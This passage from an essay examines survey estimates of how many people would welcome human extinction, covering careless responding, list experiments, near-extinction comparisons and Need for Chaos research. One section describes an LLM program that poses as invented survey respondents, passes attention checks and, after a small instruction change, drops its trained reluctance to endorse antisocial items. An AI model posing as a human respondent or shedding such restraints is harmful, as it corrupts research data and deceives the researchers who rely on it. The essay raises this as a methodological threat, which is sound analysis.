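In the first two experiments, Westwood and colleagues had already removed everyone who failed an attention check or answered very fast, so the people who couldn't name the state had passed both tests. Across the studies, the median estimate of support for violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier work. Careless answers explain only part of that drop, because the new questions also described a particular crime instead of "violence" in general.

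Joke answers distorted the results less. In one experiment, the researchers asked respondents whether they had ever been bitten by a shark, and marked 2.7 per cent as likely to be joking. Removing them, along with people who had given answers that favoured their party but contradicted plain evidence, lowered average support only from 1.42 to 1.39 on a five-point scale.

People who forget where a story took place may still give a considered answer to a simple question, so it would be wrong to set c at 19 or 31 per cent for the extinction surveys. Between 80 and 87 per cent of the inattentive respondents said that the attacker should face criminal charges, so most of them weren't clicking at random on that item. The extinction question is short and involves no story, but few people have ever considered it, which makes a careless answer more tempting.

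### AI programs that answer surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to answer online surveys by itself. The program takes on the age, education, income and home state of an invented person, keeps its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, and makes plausible typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks in 6,000 trials.

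Such programs could raise or lower the share of respondents who welcome extinction. Westwood's program never endorsed two items on Need for Chaos, a scale that measures the wish to see the existing social order destroyed, probably because the model's developers had trained it to avoid antisocial statements. A sample full of such programs would probably understate how many people say extinction would be good. But a small change to the instructions removed this restriction, and someone who wanted an alarming headline could instruct a program to answer "good" every time.

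Researchers disagree about how common these programs are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* estimates that they produced 1 per cent or less of responses everywhere except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where 11 to 16 per cent seemed to come from programs, mostly older and cruder ones. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that 6 to 41 per cent of respondents failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

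Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members. Their objection is reasonable, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Either way, answers from AI programs can't explain the 2022 figure for extinction, because that survey took place four months before ChatGPT was released. They are a much more serious problem for anyone who repeats the survey now.

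### People who hide what they think

The evidence so far suggests that the true share is lower than 6.65 per cent. But some people may welcome extinction and be ashamed to say so. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, set out four conditions for this kind of error. Respondents must have in mind someone whose opinion they care about, and must believe that this person could find out their answer, would prefer a different one, and could make them suffer for the answer they gave, if only through embarrassment.

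An anonymous online survey weakens most of these conditions, since no interviewer is listening. But people can be embarrassed to admit a view even to themselves, and a parent may not want to acknowledge thinking that the world would be better without people. In some circles, though, people show off a bleak view of humanity.

A list experiment lets people reveal a view without stating it. The researcher divides respondents into two groups at random. People in one group see four harmless statements, such as "Cities should plant more trees", and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group see the same four plus "It would be good if humanity died out". If the first group agrees with 2.00 statements on average and the second with 2.07, the researcher concludes that 7 per cent agree with the extra one. The researcher can't tell what an individual thinks unless that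 person agrees with all the statements or none.

This privacy costs a great deal of precision, because differences of opinion about trees and the other harmless topics add noise. If about half the respondents agree with each harmless statement, independently of the others, the counts have a standard deviation of about 1. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.124,

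or 12 points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people has a margin of about 1.6 points. To match it, a list experiment would need about 60,000 respondents. Choosing statements that few people would accept together reduces the noise, but not by nearly enough for an opinion this rare.

Careless answers also distort list experiments. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If 9 per cent of respondents do this, they add 4.5 points to the estimate, more than the 3 points they would add to an estimate from a direct question with three answers.

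Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments run through the end of 2017. The bias from people hiding their views was usually under 10 percentage points, and in studies of prejudice there was almost none. They also found that at ordinary sample sizes a direct question usually gives the more accurate estimate, because the list experiment adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. This is only mildly reassuring for extinction, where a bias of even 4 or 5 points would be very large.

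Some respondents hide their views and others answer carelessly, and these errors can cancel each other out, so the published number can look right even when both are large. If 12 per cent of respondents answer at random and half of those who truly welcome extinction deny it, p is about 6 per cent, close to the figure the surveys reported.

### Checks that a better survey would add

The cheapest improvement is to ask the question again near the end, with the answers in a different order. A person who chooses at random will say "good" both times with a probability of one in nine, so the share who say it twice is c/9 + (1 − c)p, where c is the share of people who answer carelessly and p is the share of careful people who say "good". This share stays at 6.65 per cent if everyone is sincere, but falls to 4 per cent if 12 per cent are careless. Researchers can estimate c by multiplying the drop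 by 4.5, provided that careful people don't change their minds. The badness rating in the 2024 survey accidentally provided a similar check, since some people's ratings contradicted their first answers.

A reversed item will expose people who always pick the positive answer, which repeating the same question won't do. The survey could ask whether it would be good or bad if human beings were still alive in 100 years. Someone who welcomes extinction should say "bad", while a person who approves of everything will say "good" to both questions. Kennedy and colleagues found that such people still approved of everything when the order of the answers was changed, so they must have been looking for the positive answer, not just clicking the top one.

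A survey should also ask everyone to explain their answer in a sentence or two. Mercer asked respondents what they would like politicians to know about their lives, and 12 per cent wrote gibberish, empty praise or something irrelevant. On the extinction question, the explanations would also separate people who are worried about wildlife from people who are joking. Explanations are weaker evidence than they used to be, though, because a fluent one no longer proves that the respondent thought about the question or even read it. According to a survey that Westwood cites, 34 per cent of a Prolific sample in 2024 admitted using AI to write such answers.

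Finally, the survey needs a question in the same format as the main one that nobody could sincerely get wrong, such as whether an hour is longer than a minute, shorter, or the same length. Random clickers will be wrong two times out of three, so 6 per cent wrong answers would suggest that c, the share of respondents who click at random, is about 9 per cent. A question about whether respondents have visited the space station would help identify jokers and people who say yes to everything.

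Before collecting data, researchers should decide which respondents these checks will remove, because a bad filter can make a sample worse. Mercer tried keeping only the respondents whose names and addresses matched a national file of voters. This removed 64 per cent of the sample, and the share who said yes to almost everything rose from 7 to 12 per cent, because many honest people had refused to give their address. People who think humanity should die out may be unusually reluctant to cooperate with a survey, so researchers should publish the share who say "good" both before and after the removals.

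## Whether extinction is judged uniquely bad

People who say that human extinction would be bad may be thinking mainly of eight billion deaths or mainly of all the future human life that would be lost. Researchers can tell these views apart by also asking about near-extinction, a catastrophe that kills most people but leaves enough survivors for humanity to recover. Someone concerned mainly with the deaths would be almost as horrified if a few million people survived.

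### Comparing extinction with near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He believed most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, though he cited no survey evidence. He himself thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was "very much greater".

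Parfit's reason was the size of the future that humanity could lose. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the most total happiness, would count all the happy lives that would never be lived. Others, who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would regret losing the greatest achievements, which were still to come.

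People who judge a catastrophe by its victims will say that the step from peace to near-extinction is worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction, because nearly all the deaths come in the first step. They can still think extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

Schubert and colleagues were the first to test the prediction. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because "peace" has pleasant associations, and they didn't specify the kind of catastrophe. They also lowered the death toll in the near-extinction from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more believable.

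Whether extinction is judged uniquely bad depends on how bad it would be to lose humanity's whole future, and on the death toll of the catastrophe used for comparison. If the death of everyone alive counts as a loss of 1, the loss of humanity's future can be written as F on the same scale. If humanity is certain to recover from losing 80 per cent of its members, going from no catastrophe to near-extinction is a loss of 0.8, and going from near-extinction to extinction is a further loss of 0.2 + F. The second loss is larger, making extinction uniquely bad, for anyone who thinks F is more than 0.6. With a death toll of 99 per cent, F would have to be more than 0.98.

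Some philosophers would put F far higher than that. Schubert and colleagues quote an estimate by Nick Bostrom that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, which is more than a million times the present population.

But a respondent may doubt that humanity would recover. If r is the chance of recovery, near-extinction also brings a chance of 1 − r that the future is lost, and extinction is uniquely bad only if

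(2r − 1) × F > 0.6.

Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad depends on how likely they think recovery from near-extinction is, as well as on how much they value the future. Someone who puts the chance of recovery at 75 per cent will judge extinction uniquely bad only if their F is above 1.2. If they put the chance at 50 per cent or less, they will never judge it uniquely bad, whatever their F, because near-extinction would already remove at least half of the future's expected value.

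### Five versions of the question

Participants first ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which step was greater in terms of badness. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version:

- **Control:** a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 per cent of people, or everyone.
- **Zebras:** the same, but the catastrophe kills zebras.
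- **Sterilization:** the catastrophe leaves 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children, and kills no one.
- **Reminder:** the control version, with a request to consider the long-term consequences. The text adds that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent and go on to a long future, but would have no future after extinction.
- **Utopia:** if humanity survives, it enjoys a very long future without war, crime or sadness, even if 80 per cent die first. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture are lost.

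The table shows how many of those who answered found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British adults (Study 2a) | American adults (Study 2b) | Oxford students (Study 2c) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (Study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not used | not used |
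| Sterilization | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not used | not used |
| Reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not used | not used |
| Utopia | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

In the control version, most of the British adults, American adults and Oxford students answered as Parfit had predicted.

Schubert and colleagues asked about zebras to test whether people focus on the victims. They expected participants to feel less for a dying zebra than for a dying human, and so to pay more attention to the loss of the species. The result fits this explanation, but people are also used to hearing about wildlife as species that might disappear, so they may judge zebras by a different standard rather than apply the same one with less emotion.

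The sterilization version is a better test because it is still about humans. It doubled the British share but raised the American share by only 10 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059, where the usual limit is 0.05). The miss means little, because the published P value matches a test with a continuity correction, which makes the test more cautious, and P would be 0.043 without it. The sterilization version probably has an effect in America, though perhaps a smaller one than in Britain.

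Two other chi-squared statistics printed for the British study don't match the counts in the same article. Recalculated from those counts, the statistic is about 20 instead of 8.8 for the zebras, and about 119 instead of 30 for utopia. These higher values make the results stronger, because a larger chi-squared means a difference is harder to put down to chance.

Nobody dies in the sterilization version, yet 83 per cent of the British participants and 92 per cent of the Americans ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and universal sterility as the worst. Most people therefore object to more than the killing. But some of them may have been thinking of couples who long for a child rather than the end of the species.

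### Why the answers move so easily

The reminder raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in America, even though it contained nothing that participants couldn't have worked out for themselves. In a blog post about the results, Schubert and colleagues concluded that the judgement "wasn't particularly stable", partly because most people have hardly thought about the question.

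Asking people to consider the long term may also hint at the answer the researchers hope for. The experiment can't separate people who thought again from people who took the hint. It also doesn't show that everyone who gave the more common answer had overlooked the future, although *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* (Warren, 2019) presents the control group's answers largely as a failure to reflect. About half of the British participants who read the reminder, and 61 per cent of the Americans, still thought that the step to near-extinction was worse. Some of them may care more about people who are alive now, or doubt that the survivors would recover.

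The utopia version had the largest effect, and it changes several things at once. It makes the future longer and much happier, makes recovery certain, and spells out the loss of knowledge and culture. In the calculation above, it raises both F and r. In *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, a talk on the experiments, Schubert (2018) called it "a very strong manipulation" and thought a weaker description might persuade fewer people.

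Schubert also suggested that pessimism may be a key reason people don't attach more importance to extinction. Participants in an early study by the team expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, but the Americans in the team's published survey expected it to be slightly better. If most people expect the future to be much like the present, they would have to be told it will be unusually good before they judged its loss to be worse than billions of deaths.

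All four altered versions were designed to make more people find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert told an audience member that they had not considered emphasising the victims' suffering, and the team didn't describe a grim future either. Different wording could therefore probably produce a figure below the control result of 19 to 23 per cent.

People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures the tendency to resist the first answer that comes to mind, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that careful thought leads to that judgement. But they didn't assign anyone to think harder, and people who score well may also differ in education or in what they have read, which could explain the correlation.

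Participants devoted to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, tended to judge extinction uniquely bad even without being told that survival would lead to a utopia. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through the online groups and newsletter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and kept only the 71 who named existential risk as their most important cause. The result shows that answers to the question are related to how people spend their time and money. But Parfit's argument is well known among effective altruists, so some of the 71 may have learned this answer when they learned about the cause.

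People who give the more common answer may still value humanity's survival for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between two futures with the same total number of people and equal happiness. One had a million people at a time for 300,000 years, and the other had a billion at a time for 300 years. Participants preferred the longer future, although a classical utilitarian would have no reason to prefer it because total happiness is the same in both. Some participants may have disliked the idea of a crowded planet, although a billion people is far fewer than are alive today.

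### People who ranked the outcomes differently

Only participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst went on to compare the two steps. In the control version, this filter removed 44 of 257 British participants (17 per cent), 20 of 164 Americans (12 per cent) and 34 of 99 Oxford students (34 per cent). Most of the five other possible orders don't put extinction first, so the people removed did not necessarily welcome it.

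| Order, from best to worst | A view that would lead to it |
|---|---|
| No catastrophe, extinction, near-extinction | The survivors of a near-extinction would have miserable lives. |
| Near-extinction, no catastrophe, extinction | There are too many people, but humanity should go on. |
| Near-extinction, extinction, no catastrophe | A small humanity is best, but none at all is better than the present number. |
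| Extinction, no catastrophe, near-extinction | It would be good if everyone died, but not if some were left to suffer. |
| Extinction, near-extinction, no catastrophe | The fewer people there are, the better. |

Schubert and colleagues don't report in their article how many people chose each order, though they have posted their data online. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because a person who misread the instructions and listed the worst outcome first would give the same order as someone who thinks that the fewer people there are, the better.

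Mistakes probably account for many of these answers. When an audience member asked about them, Schubert said that he wouldn't read much into them, recalling Scott Alexander's point that online surveys always attract some baffling responses. Results from the other groups support this view. The expected ranking was also missing from the answers of 6 of the 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk (8 per cent) and 38 of the 418 British and American participants in the zebra version (9 per cent). It is hard to believe that many people in the first group want humanity to die out, or that many in the second want zebras to.

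Mistakes may not explain all the failed rankings. British participants failed more often with humans (17 per cent) than with zebras (10 per cent), a gap slightly larger than its 6-point margin of error. Among the Oxford students, 34 per cent failed in the control version but only 15 per cent in the utopia version. Some students in the control group may have thought it better to die with everyone else than to live among the ruins, which would make no sense if the survivors were heading for a utopia. But students who would welcome extinction because human life contains so much suffering would also have less reason to do so in the utopia version, so the rankings can't provide a second estimate of the share who think extinction would be good. That share was about 7 per cent of Americans in the direct surveys.

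The filter doesn't explain the effect of the utopia version. Even if everyone it removed from the British control group would have called extinction uniquely bad, and nobody it removed from the British utopia group would have, the shares would be 37 per cent in the control group and 67 per cent in the utopia group, still 30 points apart. The filter also kept most people who clicked at random from reaching the question about the two steps, because a random ordering of three outcomes matches the expected ranking only one time in six.

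The main result is that 77 per cent of those who answered in the British control group did not find extinction uniquely bad. Because of the filter, all of them had just ranked extinction as the worst of the three outcomes. They were therefore not indifferent to it, and nothing in their answers suggests that they would accept it.

### How high a priority people give to preventing extinction

The priority people give to preventing extinction may also indicate how much they mind it, but this too depends on how researchers ask. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans by Coleman and colleagues, 62.7 per cent agreed that lowering the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" for governments and society. The median respondent thought that 2 per cent of the world's income currently goes towards reducing the risk, and that 11 per cent should.

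In 2024, the researchers asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8 (least important), and extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
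| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

Sixth place poorly describes what most people thought. An even spread of answers over all eight ranks would give a standard deviation of √((8² − 1)/12) = 2.29. The figure for extinction is higher, so answers must have clustered towards the two ends of the scale, with many people ranking extinction at or near the bottom and a sizeable group ranking it at or near the top.

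The obvious explanation for the gap between the two surveys is that it is easy to agree that one worthy goal should come first when no others are mentioned. The same person might have agreed just as readily about healthcare. Respondents who agree with every statement would also have raised the 62.7 per cent figure, but couldn't have had the same effect on a ranking.

Other answers in the 2022 survey cast further doubt on the 62.7 per cent. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became the very highest priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China, far above the median estimates of the actual risk. Of the 185 Americans, 132 (71.4 per cent) set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standard preventing extinction should not yet be the highest priority.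 Yet 116 had agreed that it should be, so at least 63 people gave conflicting answers.

Fatalism doesn't seem to explain the low ranking. In the 2022 survey, 92.4 per cent said humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. In 2024, participants thought governments could do the most and ordinary citizens the least. They may still have doubted anyone knows which measures would work, or felt that people who are ill or homeless today should come first.

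### Two failed attempts to change priorities

Coleman and colleagues twice tried to make people give extinction a higher priority. In their first attempt, an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the question about a city of one million people more than halved the required likelihood. It also reduced the share of participants whose required likelihood was higher than their own estimate, from 75.1 to 62.7 per cent. If people based their priorities on such figures, they should then have given extinction more weight.

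The city question did not clearly change the priority people gave to reducing extinction risks. Participants weighed reducing extinction risks against healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risks). The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it. The margin of error on that 0.10 difference is about 0.18, so the city question could have had a small effect, but not a large one.

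In the other experiment, about half of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected value by multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. By this method, a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth as much as saving 100 for certain. The lesson included the example of a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but worth preparing for because it could kill thousands. Most participants learned the method, with 85.4 per cent solving at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply it to extinction.

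The average priority was −0.69 with the training and −0.68 without it, and the required likelihood barely changed either. However, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 12 per cent to 5, so more of the trained participants thought that extinction was too unlikely to come first (77.0 per cent, against 60.9 per cent of the others). The training was meant to show that small risks can matter, but its main effect may have been to make people give lower estimates.

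Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but they also say that participants may have failed to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have been reasoning in roughly this way. Their own results give a reason to doubt that priorities are fixed. Without the city question or the training, participants gave slightly more priority to extinction in one experiment (0.54) and to the other issues in the other (−0.68). Both experiments recruited Americans through Prolific, two months apart, and labelled the ends of the scale almost identically. But in the experiment with the higher average, everyone had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone in the world if it happened. Reading this may have influenced participants more than the city question or the training did, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

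None of the eight issues in the ranking was a catastrophe that humanity would survive. The low rank of extinction could therefore reflect a general reluctance to spend money on unlikely disasters, and it does not show whether people would rather prevent extinction than near-extinction. Coleman and colleagues recommend making that comparison in future work. The Oregon Research Institute plans to ask people about both extinction and global catastrophes that might lead to it, and to have them weigh action on these risks against basic needs and less catastrophic hazards.

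## Wanting the world or the social order to end

Pollsters rarely ask whether human extinction would be good, but they often ask whether AI might cause it. Most Americans now say it might, which is a sign of fear rather than approval.

In September 2026 the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. To reduce the risks, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 58 per cent wanted a pause, compared with 60 and 44 per cent of Donald Trump's voters.

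In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People who would welcome extinction have no reason for such concern, so they are probably among the 25 per cent who were not concerned. That group also includes people who think AI is harmless, so its size does not measure acceptance of extinction. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. At least 11 per cent of respondents therefore wanted the standards without being concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

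YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with that worry rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026. Among conservatives it barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. The rise is not evidence that more liberals want humanity to end, because such figures measure worry rather than approval.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

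Questions about the end of the world come closer to measuring approval, because many religious people look forward to it. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire on the subject through six pilot studies with 2,079 people. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* lists the five dimensions it covers:

- how soon the end will come
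- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or some other supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad.

For their main study, Billet and colleagues recruited 1,409 American adults from six groups: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third believed the world would end within their lifetime.

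Most of that third probably weren't thinking of human extinction. Only 7 per cent of Americans in YouGov's 2022 survey said the human species would last less than 100 years. Anyone who expects extinction in their own lifetime should have given that answer. The two samples differ, and many people in the YouGov survey were unsure, but these factors seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Billet told DW that people mean different things by "the end". Some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into something better, or the destruction of the Earth by a comet or a solar flare. A respondent who says that "the end" will be good could have any of these in mind.

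*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that, of the six groups, evangelical Protestants and Muslims had the most positive view of the end, often seeing it as a necessary step towards a better state. People with no religion scored very low on this measure. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) adds that Muslims had the highest average on all five dimensions, and that in most groups younger people held stronger beliefs about the end than older people.

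A group's average score does not show how many of its members think the end will be good, since a few people who strongly agree can raise it as much as many who agree only mildly. Any figure for the whole sample also depends on how many people the researchers recruited from each religion. If half of Muslims and a fifth of everyone else saw the end as good, the overall share would be 25 per cent in a sample that was one-sixth Muslim, but 20 per cent in a sample that was 1 per cent Muslim, which is roughly the Muslim share of American adults.

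### Why believers may expect a good end

In the interview, Billet said that some people expect "a restoration of the Earth, especially for the righteous". Christians and Muslims also traditionally expect the dead to rise. Believers who hope for this look forward to a world with more people than ever before, which is nearly the opposite of human extinction. People with no religion are the most likely to think that nothing human would follow the end of the world, and they liked the idea least.

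Five studies described by PsyPost found that people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios than people who did not. Lifshin, one of the researchers, attributed this to the psychological protection the belief gives. A survey could therefore record believers as accepting extinction even though they don't think anyone would cease to exist.

Billet and colleagues also tested how these beliefs relate to the way people respond to danger. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds, these actions included spending 10 per cent of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing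 the government.

| Belief | How people who held it more strongly responded |
|---|---|
| The end is near | They saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. |
| Humans will cause the end | They saw the risk as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. |
| God or a supernatural force will cause the end | They gave less support to extreme action. |
| I have some influence over the end | They tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action. |
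| The end will be good | They tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action. |

The last result puzzled the researchers, who had reason to expect that people who think the end will be good would do nothing to stop it. The result held after they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking.

One possible explanation is that the risks in the study weren't the end these people hope for. A Christian who longs for the Second Coming may regard a nuclear war or a debt crisis as an ordinary evil and want the government to prevent it. Another is that martial law or a revolution appeals to some people for reasons mostly unrelated to the risk. People who tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes could also produce the pattern, because they would agree that the end will be good, that the risk is tolerable and that the government should take drastic steps.

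People who thought the end would be good were no more likely to want to let disasters happen. Those who believed that God or another supernatural force will cause the end were less willing to support costly measures to prevent disasters, but that is far from helping to bring one about. The study is observational, so it can't show that any of these beliefs changed how people responded.

### The Need for Chaos scale

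Some people want the social order to end, whatever happens to the world. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define need for chaos as a desire for a fresh start through the destruction of established structures. They think it arises when people who crave status and will dominate others to get it feel society has pushed them aside. Such people do badly under the existing order and may expect to do better in the confusion after it collapses.

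Petersen and colleagues studied this attitude in eight American surveys of 10,921 people in total between 2018 and 2022. In the survey they used to develop the scale, 1,004 adults rated their agreement with 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers kept the seven statements that best measured a single attitude. The average score was 0.17 after conversion to a 0-to-1 range, or about 2 on the original 1-to-7 range, so most participants disagreed with most of the statements.

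The most detailed results for individual statements come from a German-language replication, *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (Bertrams and Krispenz, 2026), which surveyed 817 German speakers through Prolific. It reports the average and standard deviation for each statement, from which readers can calculate the largest share of respondents who could have agreed with it.

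Anyone who agreed with a statement chose 5, 6 or 7, which is at least 4 points above the bottom of the scale. The square of that distance is at least 16. Across the whole sample, the average squared distance from the bottom of the scale is

SD² + (average − 1)²,

where SD is the standard deviation. For the statement about a disaster that kills most of humanity, this comes to 1.23² + 0.60² = 1.87. If more than 1.87 ÷ 16 = 11.7 per cent of people had agreed, they alone would have pushed the figure above 1.87.

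| Statement, in shortened form | Average (1 to 7) | Largest share who could have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. | 1.45 | 9% |
| I fantasise about a disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. | 1.60 | 12% |
| Society should burn to the ground. | 1.48 | 9% |
| When I think about our political and social institutions, I think "just let them all burn". | 1.83 | 16% |
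| We can't fix our social institutions and need to tear them down and start again. | 1.83 | 15% |
| I need chaos around me because I get bored when nothing happens. | 1.80 | 14% |
| Sometimes I feel like destroying beautiful things. | 1.41 | 7% |

The true shares may be well below these limits.

Verasight's *About seven in ten reject the idea* reports that 14 per cent of 1,000 American adults agreed in early 2025 that "American society should be burned to the ground", including 4 per cent who strongly agreed. At most 9 per cent of the German speakers in Bertrams and Krispenz's sample agreed with the equivalent statement. This could be a real difference between the countries, but the German-speaking sample was not representative. Two thirds of it were men, the average age was 34, and it leaned slightly to the left.

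Agreement depends heavily on what would be destroyed. In the same week, 29 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement about letting institutions burn, according to Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'*. That is twice the share who agreed with the statement about society, and more than half of those who agreed about institutions did so only "somewhat".

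Many of those who say they would let the institutions burn still take part in politics. In a Penn State poll after the 2024 election, 27 per cent of people who had attended a political rally or campaign event agreed with the statement, the same share as among non-voters. Someone who campaigns for a candidate presumably hopes to win power through the existing institutions, so for many people the statement is probably a way to express anger at those in charge.

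### A disaster with survivors

Only one of the seven statements involves deaths on a scale close to human extinction. People who agree with it fantasise about a natural disaster that kills most people and lets a small group of survivors begin again. The fantasy requires survivors, so someone who wants humanity to die out has good reason to disagree with the statement.

Those who agree may picture themselves in the small group of survivors. That would fit Petersen and colleagues' theory, since people who feel society has denied them their proper status could hope for a higher one in that group. In Schubert and colleagues' experiment on ranking catastrophes, such people might have ranked near-extinction as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. They should not be counted among people who welcome extinction.

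The statement is also about fantasising, which is much weaker than wanting. People who enjoy films and novels about the last survivors of a plague could truthfully agree with it and still be horrified by a real plague. In the slightly different German version, respondents are asked whether they *like* to imagine the disaster. The disaster is natural in both versions, so agreeing doesn't show whether a person would do anything to cause it.

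Published results don't give a precise American figure for this statement. In an article that Asia Times republished, Dannagal Young and Kevin Arceneaux report a YouGov survey of 1,600 Americans from early 2025. Fewer than 20 per cent agreed with each of the four statements they used from the scale, including this one. With upper limits of 20 per cent in America and 12 per cent among German speakers, it isn't clear whether the fantasy is more or less common than the view that extinction would be good.

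Researchers could test how much the survivors matter by giving a random half of respondents a version in which the disaster kills everyone. If 10 per cent agreed with the original and 5 per cent with the new version, a survey with about 435 people per version would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Both versions should ask whether the disaster would be good, not whether respondents fantasise about it, because people might fantasise more about one disaster just because they enjoy that story more.

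### How many people score high

Estimates of how many people have a strong need for chaos range from 5 to 40 per cent, even though they all come from overlapping teams of researchers. The highest is from an early working paper, *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, whose abstract states that chaotic motives have "some hold" in up to 40 per cent of the American population. That phrase could cover people with only a faint sympathy for destruction, and a definition that broad can produce large numbers. For example, Verasight's figure for letting institutions burn would rise from 29 to 57 per cent if "neither agree nor disagree" counted as some hold.

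A 2021 study by Arceneaux and colleagues grouped respondents by their patterns of answers. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* puts the chaos-seekers at about 15 per cent of Americans. About 5 per cent of Americans scored highest and seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. The other 10 per cent, whom the researchers call "rebuilders", would destroy institutions but take no pleasure in disasters. PsyPost's *Need for Chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* quotes the researchers as putting chaos-seekers at 20 per cent and saying that a considerable fraction of them imag
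ine rebuilding society without violence.

Arceneaux told Science News that the rebuilders "don't want to hurt people". This is hard to reconcile with the disaster fantasy, which Bertrams and Krispenz group with the statements about rebuilding. They found that dividing the seven statements into two sets, one about enjoying destruction and one about starting again, fitted the answers better than treating all seven as a single attitude. A person can agree with most of the second set and still reject the disaster fantasy, but anyone who agrees with the fantasy is imagining a new start in which billions of people die.

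Consistent enthusiasm for destruction seems to be very rare in the German sample. Three quarters of the participants averaged below 2 across the seven statements, and nobody averaged above 5.29. Some of the higher scores may come from people who answered without reading the statements. Someone who clicks at random will average about 4, far above most sincere participants. If even 3 or 4 per cent of a sample answered this way, they could make up much of a high-scoring group of 5 per cent.

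### Objections to the scale

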